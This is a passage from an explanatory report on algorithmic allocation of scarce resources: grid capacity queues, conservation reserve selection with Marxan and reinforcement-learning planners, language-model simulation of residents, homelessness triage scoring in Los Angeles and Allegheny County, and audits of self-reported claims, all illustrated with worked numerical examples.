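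An order of priority helps little where the grid has no capacity left to allocate. Gelderland Magazine's *Netcongestie Gelderland* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, new requests in all or part of sixteen municipalities around Doetinchem, in the eastern Netherlands, will go on a waiting list until at least July. Some applicants can accept less than full-time access instead. According to ACM, large users on the national high-voltage grid can get capacity for at least 85% of the hours in a year at about half the usual tariff. They may have to do without it for up to 1,314 hours a year, with notice by the day before. A cold store that can chill its rooms in advance might accept that, but a hospital couldn't unless it had a dependable supply of its own.

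Grid operators are also trying to process requests faster. In April 2025 PJM announced it would work with Google and Tapestry, a grid-software project at Google's parent company, on AI tools for handling applications from new power plants. In November 2026 PJM proposed studying power plants and large users together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Faster studies help when paperwork causes the delay, but they don't add capacity to a full line.

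Software that only checks whether a form is complete can change who gets power, because an applicant whose form it wrongly rejects may lose their place in the queue. A language model that sorted requests into the Dutch categories would have more influence. It might have to decide whether a care home counts as shared housing, which has priority, or as an ordinary business, which doesn't. The home's owner would need to see that classification and be able to have a person correct any mistake before the operator gave the capacity to somebody else.

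## Zoning land for conservation, farming and building

Mistakes in allocating land are harder to undo than mistakes in allocating energy or water. A grid operator that connects the wrong applicant can add capacity later, and a river authority can divide next year's water differently. But it is hard to turn a housing estate back into a meadow, and a forest that has lost most of its species may not recover them after the logging stops.

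Land is also harder to divide than water. The proportional rule could give the wetland in the example basin 18.75 units of water, but a parcel of land usually goes into a nature reserve whole or stays out. One farmer may lose a field while the farmer next door loses nothing, so fairness depends more on compensation. A parcel's value depends on the parcels around it. Two adjoining woods can support animals that neither could support alone, and few people want a school beside a slaughterhouse. A planner therefore has to compare combinations of parcels, which is too much work to do by hand.

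### How Marxan chooses a reserve

Marxan is a free program for choosing reserves, and the most widely used of its kind, according to Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues (2020), in *Marxan User Manual*. The user divides a region into parcels, lists the species and habitats worth protecting, and sets a target for each, such as 30% of every habitat. The program then looks for the set of parcels with the lowest score:

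score = cost of the chosen parcels + b × length of the reserve's boundary + penalties for missed targets

A higher b favours one compact reserve over scattered fragments. The penalty is zero for a species that reaches its target and the full amount for one that the reserve misses completely. The targets are therefore soft constraints, like those in CalSim.

Even 100 parcels allow more than 10^30 possible reserves, so Marxan doesn't check them all. It usually relies on simulated annealing, which adds or removes parcels at random. Marxan always keeps a change that lowers the score. Early in a run, it also keeps some that raise it, which helps it escape from mediocre solutions.

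Different runs can end with different reserves, so users count how often each parcel appears. The owner of a parcel that appears in 30 of 100 runs can reasonably argue that another would do, but will struggle to suggest a substitute if it appears in 95.

Simulated annealing can also waste money, leaving somebody to bear costs that don't help wildlife. *Exact integer linear programming solvers outperform simulated annealing* (Schuster, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) compared it with programs that can find the exact best solution. In the British Columbia case, those programs' plans were 12 to 30% cheaper, according to the preprint, *Integer linear programming outperforms simulated annealing for solving conservation planning problems*.

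Marxan also treats its species records as complete. Biologists search more often near roads and research stations, so the program may put reserves there instead of in equally rich forests farther away that have few or no records.

### Four parcels and two meanings of cost

"Cost" in Marxan is whatever the user enters. Suppose four square parcels, A to D, lie in a row. Rare orchids grow on A and C, rare frogs live on B and D, and the reserve should include at least one parcel with orchids and one with frogs. A and B are steep, cheap land where poor families graze goats and cut firewood. C and D are flat, expensive land that wealthy owners lease out.

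| Cost, in thousands of dollars | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land price | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Household income lost in a year | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Each side of a parcel has a length of 1, b is 1, and each missed target adds 10.

| Reserve | Boundary | Penalty | Score with land price | Score with lost income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| B and C | 6 | 0 | 13 | 14 |
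| C and D | 6 | 0 | 16 | 10 |
| A and D | 8 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| A alone | 4 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The program puts the reserve on the poor families' land when it uses land prices and on the wealthy owners' land when it uses lost income, although the wildlife and the targets are the same in both cases.

But counting lost income doesn't always protect poor people. If the wealthy owners earned $8,000 from each parcel, C and D would score 22 and the reserve would move back to A and B. It would also move back if a survey counted only what the families sell. If they sold $1,000 worth of goods from each parcel and used the rest themselves, A and B would score 8, against 10 for C and D.

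The recommendation also depends on the units. If an analyst counted ten years of lost income, the score of C and D would rise to 46, while having no reserve would still score 20. The program would then recommend protecting nothing until somebody raised the penalties.

*Costs in conservation* explains that expanding the Mbaracayú reserve in Paraguay affects smallholders, ranching businesses and multinational soybean producers, and that the choice of whose costs to count changes the reserve's shape. In *Opportunity costs*, Adams, Pressey and Naidoo (2010) separated these groups' losses and found that planning around one group's losses can shift the burden to the others. An agency should therefore keep a cost layer for each group and publish what each would lose, even if the program needs a single total.

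Planners often have no data on how the cost of protecting an area varies from place to place. *Integrating local ecological knowledge into systematic conservation planning for seahorse conservation* lacked such data and used area as the cost instead. This suited a protected area with few staff, but it counted a busy fishing spot as no more costly to protect than an unused one of equal size. In the Philippines, Kockel, Ban and colleagues (2020) used fishers' own knowledge to map where they fish, so that a plan could spread the losses more evenly (*Addressing distribution equity in spatial conservation prioritization for small-scale fisheries*).

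### What users of the Great Barrier Reef could change

Marxan's developers adapted it from an earlier program for the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA), which rezoned the whole park between 1999 and 2004. Day (2020) compares the park's size to that of Japan or Italy. According to GBRMPA, the main aim was to protect examples of every habitat in no-take zones, where fishing is illegal, while limiting the harm to existing users.

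Marxan produced possible layouts for the no-take zones, but it couldn't handle the park's eight types of zone and didn't draw the final map, according to *Use and limitations of decision support systems/tools* on Panorama, a website of conservation case studies. Its main benefit was to supply figures that helped planners improve the no-take network. Panorama adds that social and economic data rarely come in a form that such programs can use, so people had to bring in much of that information themselves.

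The public had two formal opportunities to comment, according to GBRMPA's *Report on the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Zoning Plan*. The first ran from May to August 2002, before there was a draft plan, and the second ran from June to August 2003, when people could comment on the draft. GBRMPA also published its *Basis for Zoning Decisions Report* (2003) as a consultation draft, so people could dispute the reasons for the zones as well as their boundaries.

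Panorama's *Written public submissions during the planning* counts more than 10,190 submissions in the first phase and 21,500 in the second. GBRMPA gave out free maps on which people could mark the places that mattered to them. Some cross-hatched the entire map and claimed to fish everywhere, which was less useful to the planners than a fisher marking three favourite reefs. An irrigator who exaggerates a claim may get more water, but claiming the whole map would achieve little in Marxan, because an equal claim on every parcel hardly changes how the parcels rank.

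The final plan put at least 20% of each of the park's 70 bioregions into no-take zones, according to eAtlas, an Australian environmental data site. Under this minimum, a fishing club could argue for closing a different reef in the same bioregion, but it couldn't keep the whole bioregion open.

Fishing lobbies objected loudly that the zones would damage commercial fishers' livelihoods and exclude recreational fishers from favourite places. The expansion went ahead anyway. *Effective public participation is fundamental for marine conservation* reports that no-take zones grew from less than 5% of the park to more than 33%, or 117,000 square kilometres. The Australian government later paid more than A$200 million in assistance to fishing businesses and others affected by the zones, though money is a poor substitute for recreational fishers' access to their favourite places.

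### A planner that learns which land to protect

Marxan normally chooses a whole reserve from one survey, but agencies take years to acquire the land, and the wildlife changes in the meantime. In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train CAPTAIN, a planner that can choose land to protect one step at a time.

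At each step, a neural network receives facts about every parcel, such as how many unprotected species live there and how much of the remaining budget protecting it would use. The network estimates which parcel to protect next. The simulation then moves forward as people disturb more land and the climate changes. The reward depends on how many species survive.

Silvestro and colleagues ran 250 simulations of each comparison.

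| How CAPTAIN worked | Compared with | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| New full survey at every step | Random choice | 26% more species protected |
| New citizen-science survey at every step, with errors | Random choice | 24.9% more species protected |
| One full survey at the start | Random choice | 20% more species protected |
| One survey, with all land protected at once | Marxan | 9.2% better at preventing species loss |
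| New full survey at every step | Marxan, also adding one parcel at a time | 18.5% less species loss |

Repeated surveys by volunteers did better than a single perfect survey, which helps agencies with little money. CAPTAIN beat Marxan in 64% of the simulations in which both chose all the protected areas at once.

The gap was wider on data for 1,517 tree species in Madagascar. With a budget for at most 10% of the land, CAPTAIN protected at least 10% of every species' range in 68% of its runs, while Marxan did so in at most 2%. But Marxan normally minimizes the cost of meeting its targets, and the researchers had to adapt it to a fixed budget. They also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan's simulated annealing, which the exact solvers had already outperformed, so a test against those solvers would show more clearly how much the learning adds.

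In one simulation, a planner rewarded only for the area it protected picked the cheapest parcels. It protected 27.6% more land than random choice, but 13.6% more species died out. This result should worry governments that have promised to protect a certain percentage of their land.

In the Madagascar test, land cost more where people had disturbed it more. A family that gathers food in a forest without damaging it would therefore live on some of the cheapest land in the model.

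A newer version of CAPTAIN chooses land to restore. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) tried it on data from South America's Atlantic Forest, giving cost the same weight in each run.

| What else the planner valued | Carbon captured, tonnes per hectare | Species left without protection |
|---|---|---|
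| Carbon only | 69.3–70 | 42–55 |
| Carbon and biodiversity equally | 54.3–58.8 | 3–16 |
| Biodiversity only | 30.1–36.9 | 2–8 |

The equal weighting looks like a good compromise, since it gives up about a fifth of the carbon and protects most of the species the carbon plan misses. The weights also determine whose land the program selects. Only 34.5% of the areas in the carbon plan overlapped with those in the biodiversity plan, so switching between them would affect largely different people.

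The model estimates the cost of each area by averaging its elevation, its travel time to a town and the dollar value of its crops. A poor family's low-value field can look cheap to take, as parcels A and B did when cost was measured by land price. The model leaves out the interests and support of Indigenous and local communities, though Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge that final decisions also depend on them.

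In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose letting people compare plans, mark maps or describe their concerns, then adding this feedback to the planner's reward. Somebody would still have to choose how much weight to give this feedback relative to the biological targets.

To prevent a vocal group from dominating, the planner would compare the rating each plan gets from its least satisfied group and choose the plan with the highest. This protects a small group from losing everything, but it also gives each group a reason to rate any plan it dislikes as 0. The proposal has no field results yet.

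### Learned city layouts and simulated residents

City planners face similar choices about where to put homes, clinics and parks. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to lay out land uses and roads step by step. Its plans scored better than human designers' plans on measures such as access to services and green space. This result is useful, but the program was trained on those same measures. A human designer might have accepted a lower score to let existing shopkeepers stay, a benefit the measures wouldn't count.

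Later researchers tried to include residents in planning by simulating them. *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou, 2024) describes a language model that plays the planner and others that play thousands of residents with different backgrounds. The planner drafts a layout, the residents discuss it, and the planner revises it. To save time, only some residents speak in each round while the rest listen. In two parts of Beijing, the method did better than human experts on access to services and on ecology. It also scored best on the simulated residents' satisfaction.

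Zhou, Lin and Li (2024), in *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning*, planned land use for 1,000 distinct interests in a similar way. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a further step in which simulated residents live in the planned district and then answer interview questions about it. *LiPUP-MA* (2024) also bases its planning on residents' simulated experience.

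The evidence that simulated residents resemble real ones is mixed. In a 2024 study, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to language models. The models reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But to use this method, a city would first have to interview its residents, and simulation is supposed to save that work.

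The affordable-housing study's warning about average responses applies here too, because averages can hide a conflict that a planner needs to know about. Suppose a street has equal numbers of homeowners and tenants, and 80% of the owners but 20% of the tenants oppose a new block of flats. If half of each simulated group opposes it, the simulation matches the overall figure of 50% but doesn't show that owners and tenants disagree. A fair test would compare real and simulated answers within each group, using a plan for the place where those people live.

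Silvestro and colleagues would use simulated stakeholders only to check that their software works, and "never as a substitute for genuine stakeholder engagement". They point out that the text used to train language models under-represents Indigenous knowledge. The models may therefore be least reliable at simulating some of the people planners already overlook.

### Rights that the map leaves out

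Many people hold land or fishing grounds by custom, and their rights may not appear in the data a planning program uses. If the land registry lists no owner for parcels A and B, an analyst may enter a price of 0. This lowers their score from 10 to 6 and makes the families' land look even more suitable for the reserve.

Official recognition doesn't guarantee that a claim appears on the map either. In Girringun Sea Country, which includes part of the Great Barrier Reef, Indigenous Traditional Owners prepared an agreement on their use of marine resources. The federal and Queensland governments accredited it, and it applies on top of the ordinary zones. But the public zoning maps show only the layers that matter most to recreational users. Panorama explains that a map with every layer would be too confusing.

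The public map suits somebody planning a fishing trip, but an engineer who used it as data for an allocator would get the zones without the agreement. The program would then treat the area as if the Traditional Owners had no special rights there. Before using any map, the engineer should ask what its makers left out and check with the people who live on or use the land.

Silvestro and colleagues suggest including customary rights by converting marked hunting grounds and sacred sites into rewards or penalties that vary smoothly across the map. This may work for a hunting ground with vague edges, but a penalty still allows the program to change the use of a burial site if the other gains are large enough. A constraint that rules out any change to the site without the community's consent would be safer.

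Some communities may not want to reveal where such places are. Silvestro and colleagues recommend running the analysis on local computers so that the community keeps control of sensitive data. Planners could also mark a larger area as requiring consultation, without recording the exact site or the reason.

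## Ranking people for scarce housing

Many housing agencies in the United States have ranked homeless people by adding up their answers in an interview, so a person who leaves out an illness or a drinking problem may lose the chance of a home. By contrast, a community can ask for a sacred site to be protected while keeping it off a planner's map.

Most of the homes are supportive housing, which combines a subsidised flat with services such as mental-health care. An agency can't split a flat among claimants in proportion to their needs, so one household gets it, often for years, and the others wait for the next vacancy.

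### How a survey became a queue

Since 2012 the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the local homelessness systems it funds to assess people in a standard way and give priority to the most vulnerable. Officials call this coordinated entry. In Los Angeles, it began with pilots around Skid Row in 2010 and had spread to the whole county by 2014 (Rice, Milburn and colleagues, 2023, *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*).

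Los Angeles was one of more than a hundred local systems that chose the VI-SPDAT survey. OrgCode, one of the two groups that created it, wanted to replace older ways of choosing tenants with a score, which seemed fairer than luck, rewarding good behaviour, or first come, first served.

The interviewer asks whether the person has recently been beaten up, shares needles or owes anyone money, and whether they have planned activities that make them happy. Four or more ambulance rides in six months add a point, and so do four or more conversations with police about a crime the person witnessed. The maximum score is 17. When a flat becomes vacant, staff called matchers start with people who scored 17 and work down until they find somebody who meets the building's conditions. For example, a 40-year-old who scored 17 has to wait if the flat is for veterans over 55.

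In 2023 the news site The Markup obtained more than 130,000 Los Angeles surveys, going back to 2016, through public records requests. Its *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* reports how many people in each group scored high enough for top priority in 2021.

| Age | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |
| 25 and older | 39% | 35% | 33% |

The younger group answered a different version of the survey, on which a White person was nearly one and a half times as likely as a Black person to reach the top group.

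In a 2018 report from the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), the joint city and county agency that ran the system, Black people made up a slightly larger share of those in its permanent housing programmes than of the homeless population, while Latino people made up a slightly smaller share. These figures only partly fit the expectation that lower scores lead to fewer homes. The data LAHSA gave The Markup can't explain the difference, because they combine people who found a home on their own with those whom matchers placed.

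The gap in scores could also have arisen because White homeless people really were in more danger. To test this, Rice and colleagues at the University of Southern California and UCLA linked adults' answers to county records of what happened to them later. Black and Latino people generally got lower scores than White people even when they were more likely to come to harm. Overall, the survey was barely better than guessing at predicting harm.

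### What people tell an interviewer

Chantel Jones, a Black woman who spent most of four years in a Skid Row shelter, scored too low the first time she took the survey. Her case manager couldn't explain why. Later she took it again with a case manager she trusted more, and talked about her drinking and her mental health. Her score went up, and about a year later she moved into a studio flat.

Dennis Culhane, who studies homelessness at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that Black people may be more reluctant to describe their dealings with doctors and police. If so, two people with the same history can get different scores because one has more reason to fear the question. Case managers also had instructions not to volunteer the score or how it worked, so that clients wouldn't feel like numbers. This made matters worse, because clients who didn't know that admitting to a problem could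 help them had little reason to admit it to a stranger.

The questions also measure danger poorly. Someone who is seriously ill but avoids ambulances scores lower than someone equally ill who calls them. The People Concern, a charity that houses people in Los Angeles, had a client who was dying of cancer but might not have scored high because the client hadn't been homeless for long. Its staff asked LAHSA directly for help. That was the right thing to do, but it only helps people whose case managers know whom to call.

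Some case managers deliberately inflate their clients' scores. Evelin Montoya, who matches people with housing, told The Markup that some are "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". Others are new and untrained, so they may score clients wrongly by accident.

Inflated scores do more harm in housing than inflated claims do on a river. In the example basin, irrigators who overstated their claim by half gained about 10 units under the proportional rule, and each of the others lost 3 or 4. Suppose two people qualify for one flat, with honest scores of 14 and 12. If the second person's case manager adds three points, the second person gets the flat and the first gets nothing. The case manager may be right that the survey underrates the client, but nobody has checked whether it also underrates the other person.

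About a year after its investigation, The Markup reported that LAHSA had reduced the importance of the score. Anyone who scored 8 or more could get priority, depending on other factors, such as whether they already had the identity documents a landlord would ask for. This gives case managers much less reason to raise a 14 to a 17, but a strong reason to raise a 7 to an 8. Giving priority to people with documents also speeds up moves, but it puts people who have lost theirs while living outside at a disadvantage.

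### Nineteen questions instead of 35

To measure vulnerability better, Rice and colleagues first had to define it. They worked with a 20-member advisory board, most of whom had been homeless, and a separate group of officials and funders. Together they chose "adverse events" that would appear in county records, including jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death.

The researchers then looked for the questions and weights that would best predict those events with the least racial bias. Accuracy, low bias and a short survey are conflicting aims. The advisers thought an early version was too short and left out important subjects, so the researchers revised it.

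| | VI-SPDAT | Revised survey, as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 19 |
| Accuracy | Barely better than guessing | 11% higher |
| Bias against Black people | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| Bias against Latino people | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The fairness test measures whether the score identifies vulnerable people equally well in each racial group, not who gets a home. The gain in accuracy is also modest. If the old survey scored 55 on a scale where guessing scored 50, an 11% improvement would raise it to only 61.

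The advisory board rewrote most of the 19 questions. Members proposed wordings, voted on them online and tried them out in role-plays. One question originally asked whether people sell their medication or take it differently than prescribed. The suggested version asks whether they sell it to support themselves, and adds that a yes won't lead to punishment. Under the new instructions, case managers should not use the survey at a first meeting and should offer a break after difficult questions.

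In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients, people were comfortable with the new version, but the pilot was too small to show who would get housed. The researchers calculated the figures in the table from answers to the old questions, which the board then reworded so that people would answer differently. More honest answers may well improve the score, but the researchers fitted the weights to the less honest ones. For this reason, Rice and colleagues recommend checking the results regularly.

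Rice and colleagues also warn that a fair ranking doesn't guarantee a fair allocation. Suppose a perfectly accurate survey puts 50 of 100 people in one group above the cut-off and 30 of 100 in another. If the agency has 40 homes and draws lots among everyone above the cut-off, the first group will get about 25 and the second about 15. This is fair if homes should be allocated by need, but not if each group should get an equal share. Rice and colleagues advise against any cut-off that makes people below it ineligible, and want agencies to consider other information alongside the score.

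### What became of the evaluation

LAHSA adopted the revised survey as the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT. Los Angeles County's *A Path to Equity* describes a plan to train staff during 2025 and have them start using the tool as they finished training. Training was still going on in April 2026, according to *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026).

LAHSA also planned an evaluation with an organisation called Arc4Justice. Evaluators would ask clients and interviewers, particularly people of colour, about their experience, and analyse whether the new scores were more equitable. The plan doesn't mention comparing who moved into homes.

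Control of the homelessness system that used the tool then began to shift. The county had already created its own homelessness department to take over many of LAHSA's functions. On 11 June 2026 HUD announced that it would suspend all funding to LAHSA and the regional partnership it led. LAHSA's *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System* (2026) counts 11,423 people who were housed, sheltered or receiving services with that money.

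A judge partly blocked the suspension in August (*Federal Judge Blocks Trump Plan to Suspend Federal Funding to LAHSA*, 2026). In September LAHSA's board voted not to apply to keep its leading role (*LAHSA Declines to Continue in Key Roles for LA Region*, 2026). In October the partnership's members chose the county to run coordinated entry and the database of people's records (*LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead*, 2026). By mid-November a judge planned to approve a settlement with a timetable for changing who controls the federal money (LA Local, *Here's how LA's federal homelessness funding is changing*, 2026).

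It is unclear whether the evaluation will be completed. The agency that planned it is giving up the database needed for it, and the county would have to decide to continue the work. Until somebody publishes results, the case for LA HAT rests on the 2023 predictions and the small pilot.

Trust may be a problem for whoever takes over. The LA Civil Rights Department's *Racial Equity Audit and Study of City Services* (2026) summarises interviews with 400 Black people, half of them homeless and half in supportive housing. They trusted the systems that handle benefits and verify people's details the least, and had more trust in outreach teams that proved reliable. Rewording a question may get a more honest answer, but probably not from someone who has stopped believing that the answers make any difference.

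The handover could also change who gets housed, even if the survey stays the same. The city of Los Angeles reached a tentative deal to manage placement into the supportive housing it funds. According to the mayor's office, 91% of the homes in the city for homeless people are offered across the county, with no preference for people in the city (Newsroom America's *L.A. to Gain Control Over Who Gets Housed in City-Funded Units*, 2026). If the city puts its own residents first, someone with a score of 10 in Los Angeles could get a flat ahead of someone with a 15 in a neighbouring town. The city would also have to decide who counts as a resident, because 28.6% of people in the audit's interviews were already homeless when they arrived.

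### Predicting harm from records in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, stopped relying mainly on interviews in 2020. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Allegheny Housing Assessment, in which three models use county records to predict whether, in the next 12 months, a person will go to jail, stay in hospital for a mental-health or similar crisis, or visit an emergency room at least four times. The two medical models count only care paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

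The records include court, jail, health care and child welfare data, as well as earlier use of homelessness services. The models don't use race. Each of the three models produces a score from 1 to 20, and the program combines these into a final score from 1 to 10. A client doesn't have to describe the worst events of their life, and a case manager can't add points to the record-based score.

Some people have too little history in the county for this to work. Staff must use a backup survey for them and for anyone fleeing domestic violence, who may have been unable to seek help. The survey is made from the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted harm. The county then ranks each person by the higher of the two scores.

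Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults between January 2018 and March 2022, about two thirds of them from before the change.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score before | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average record-based score after | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Enrolled with a housing provider before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled with a housing provider after | 19.5% | 23.3% |

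The new scores no longer favoured White clients, and staff followed them. But the enrolment gap rose from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points, and Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the new tool had reduced it. The tool would still have looked successful in an evaluation that considered only scores, as the Los Angeles plan seems to.

Much of the remaining gap appears among people who took the backup survey. White clients were about twice as likely to take it, mainly because the county had less complete records on them. Among those who took it, 30% of white clients enrolled with a provider, compared with 15.4% of Black clients. Where the record-based score decided the ranking, the two groups enrolled at similar rates.

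Using the higher of two scores protects newcomers whose records make them look safer than they are, but it also gives them two chances at a high score. If two scores were unrelated and each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, either one would average 5.5, and the higher of the two would average 7.15. The county's two scores were unrelated among people who had both, which suggests that at least one of them measures danger badly for this group.

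Only 399 people's assessments included the backup survey, so these results are uncertain. White clients were also more likely to count as chronically homeless or disabled, which affects eligibility regardless of score. After adjusting for such differences, Cheng and colleagues could no longer be confident of a racial gap among people who took the backup survey. The pandemic altered housing policy in the same period, so some of the observed changes may be unrelated to the tool.

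Administrative records also have flaws. They don't show the illness of someone who stays away from hospitals, and a jail stay reflects where police patrol as well as how someone is living. Black clients in Allegheny had more complete records than White clients, which helped the models assess them. But a fuller record can reflect more jail stays and emergency room visits, which are themselves hardships.

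### Greatest need or greatest benefit

The Los Angeles and Allegheny tools both predict how badly things will go for someone, but not how much a home would help. In the terms of Elster's *Local Justice*, they serve a principle of helping the worst off. A different principle, such as helping those who would benefit most, would need a different prediction.

The difference matters most when an agency has more than one kind of help. Suppose it has one supportive flat and one temporary rent subsidy for two people, and knows each person's chance of serious harm over the next year.

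| | No help | Rent subsidy | Supportive flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 80% | 45% | 40% |
| Eli | 60% | 55% | 20% |

A ranking by need gives Dee the flat and Eli the subsidy. In a hundred such pairs, about 95 people would come to harm. Giving Eli the flat and Dee the subsidy would reduce that to 65, because Dee does nearly as well with the subsidy while Eli needs the flat. Rice and colleagues likewise say that some people with high scores may manage with less intensive help, and some with lower scores may need supportive housing.

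No agency has a table like this. An agency can look up what happened to people who got a flat, but it has to estimate what would have happened to them without one. Past decisions can also distort a prediction of need. If a flat kept a very vulnerable person out of jail, the record shows no jail stay, and a model that ignores the flat will learn that similar people are at low risk.

As with transplant patients, ranking by benefit could mean abandoning some of the sickest people. Supporters of ranking by benefit can reply that ranking by need leaves some people without housing too, and that more of them may suffer avoidable harm. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kube, Das and Fowler in which fairness constraints could increase the number of people who returned to homelessness.

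An agency could decide who gets help first based on need, and what kind of help they get based on expected benefit. In the example, both people get something, and Dee gives up 5 percentage points of safety so that Eli can gain 35, which is much easier to defend than giving Dee nothing. This approach doesn't work when there is only one flat and no subsidy, which is closer to the usual situation. Eric Rice, who led the Los Angeles study, told The Markup that these tools exist because the system doesn't have enough resources to solve the problem.

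### From flats to water and power

A river authority or a utility can run into the disclosure problem whenever it asks people what they need. Families who pump from a canal without a permit may hide their food plots from the official who could protect their water. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home may not tell the power company if they fear it will share the information. In either case, the people who trust the organization least appear to need the least. The organization should therefore explain how it will use the answers and have someone these people trust ask the questions.

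Using a backup method to measure need can also skew allocations. Suppose a water authority measures some farms' needs by meter, estimates others' from interviews, and uses the higher figure when it has both. The higher figure is more likely to be an overestimate, so farms with two figures will tend to get more water than equally needy farms with one. The authority should compare deliveries for each method as well as for the whole basin.

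An applicant either gets a home or doesn't, whereas water can be divided. If an official overestimates one farm's need by 5%, the neighbours each lose a little, and a meter may reveal the mistake before the next season. Nothing measures a housing applicant's vulnerability that directly, and an agency can hardly evict a tenant because someone else should have scored higher. Electricity is in between, because a utility usually has to switch off a whole circuit but can rotate the outages among circuits.

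A utility also should not copy Allegheny's use of personal records just because it can. To protect a customer on a ventilator, it needs to know about the ventilator and how long the battery lasts, but not whether the customer has been in jail.

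## Checking and contesting allocations in use

An outcome audit compares what each group received from an allocator with what it claimed and needed. An allocator's scores can look fairer than its outcomes, as happened with Allegheny County's new housing tool, where the outcome was enrollment with a provider.

Suppose the river authority in the example basin has followed strict seniority for three years, serving the upstream irrigators first, then the town, the smallholders and the wetland.

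| Year and supply | Upstream irrigators (claim 60) | Town (30) | Smallholders (40) | Wetland (30) | Share of all claims met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 160 units | 60 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100% |
| Second, 100 units | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 63% |
| Third, 70 units | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 44% |
| Three-year average | 100% | 78% | 42% | 33% | 69% |

Over these three years, the river supplied 330 units and claims came to 480, so any rule that hands out the whole supply would meet 69% of the total claimed. The authority could truthfully announce that figure, but it would not show whether its rule was better than the others.

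The averages for each group are more useful, but they still make the dry years look milder than they were. The smallholders' 42% average covers one year when they received their full claim, one when they received a quarter of it and one when they received nothing. Their food plots need 16 units, so the plots went short in two of the three years. The wetland dries out below 15 units, and it received none for two consecutive years. In the third year, even the town received only 10 units, less than the 12 its households need. Under the proportional rule, the same 70 units would have covered the households and the food plots and left the wetland about 2 units short.

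### Reporting by group, season and place

An annual total doesn't show whether water arrived when it was needed. Suppose that in the first year the smallholders' crops needed 10 units in spring and 30 in summer, but 25 arrived in spring and 15 in summer. The smallholders received their full 40 units, but the crops could use only 25. The wetland needs a flood in March, so 30 units in July would also appear in the table as a full delivery but would do little for the birds.

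Location matters for the same reason. Suppose the smallholders' two canal committees each claim 20 units. If the committee nearer the river took 8 of the 10 units the smallholders received in the second year, it met 40% of its claim and the other met 10%, but the table shows 25% for both.

For each group, the audit should list the amount claimed, the amount the rule awarded and the amount that arrived. If the rule awarded the smallholders 10 units and the meters show 7, somebody needs to look for a leak, a stuck gate or a neighbour pumping water out. If all 10 arrived and the smallholders still object, their complaint is about the rule.

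Someone other than the operator should do the audit. Part of it has to be done in the field, because the register may leave out families who pump water without a permit.

### Checking claims without checking everyone

The audit also relies on people having claimed honestly, a problem addressed by the audit research Das pointed to. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) study an agency that scores people partly on what they report about themselves, gives a resource to the highest scorers and can check only some of the reports. Anyone it catches lying loses the resource and pays a fine.

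Suppose the river authority has ten spare turns of water, each worth $1,000 to a farmer, and enough staff to inspect two of the ten farms that win one. A farmer who wouldn't qualify honestly thinks about inventing a larger crop. If the lie wins him a turn, he has an 80% chance of keeping it and a 20% chance of losing it and paying the fine. With a fine of $2,000, he can expect to gain:

0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $2,000 = $400

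He would probably lie. With a fine of $4,000, the expected gain is zero.

In general, claimants never gain by lying if (1 + c) × B ÷ k is at least 1, where B is the number of audits, k is the number of winners and c is the fine as a multiple of the resource's value.

| Winners the agency audits | Smallest fine that removes the gain from lying |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19 times the value of the resource |
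| 1 in 5 | 4 times |
| 1 in 2 | Equal to the value |
| All | None |

Estornell and colleagues prove that, without audits, an agency using a fixed scoring formula can keep people honest only by ignoring everything they report about themselves.

Whom to audit depends on whether the resource is scarce. If everyone above a cut-off gets the resource, the agency does best to audit at random among all those who could have gained by lying. If inspectors concentrated on farms that claim more than 2 units, farmers would claim 1.9 to avoid an audit. The agency can skip anyone whose records already prove they qualify.

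Scarcity makes the problem harder because each person's chance of winning depends on what everyone else reports, and a caught liar's place goes to the next in line. Finding the best policy can be computationally intractable even with four applicants. Auditing winners at random is a reasonable substitute, but its guarantee is weak when fines are small. If the fine only equals the value of the turn and the authority audits two winners in ten, a liar could expect to gain up to $600 more than under the best policy.

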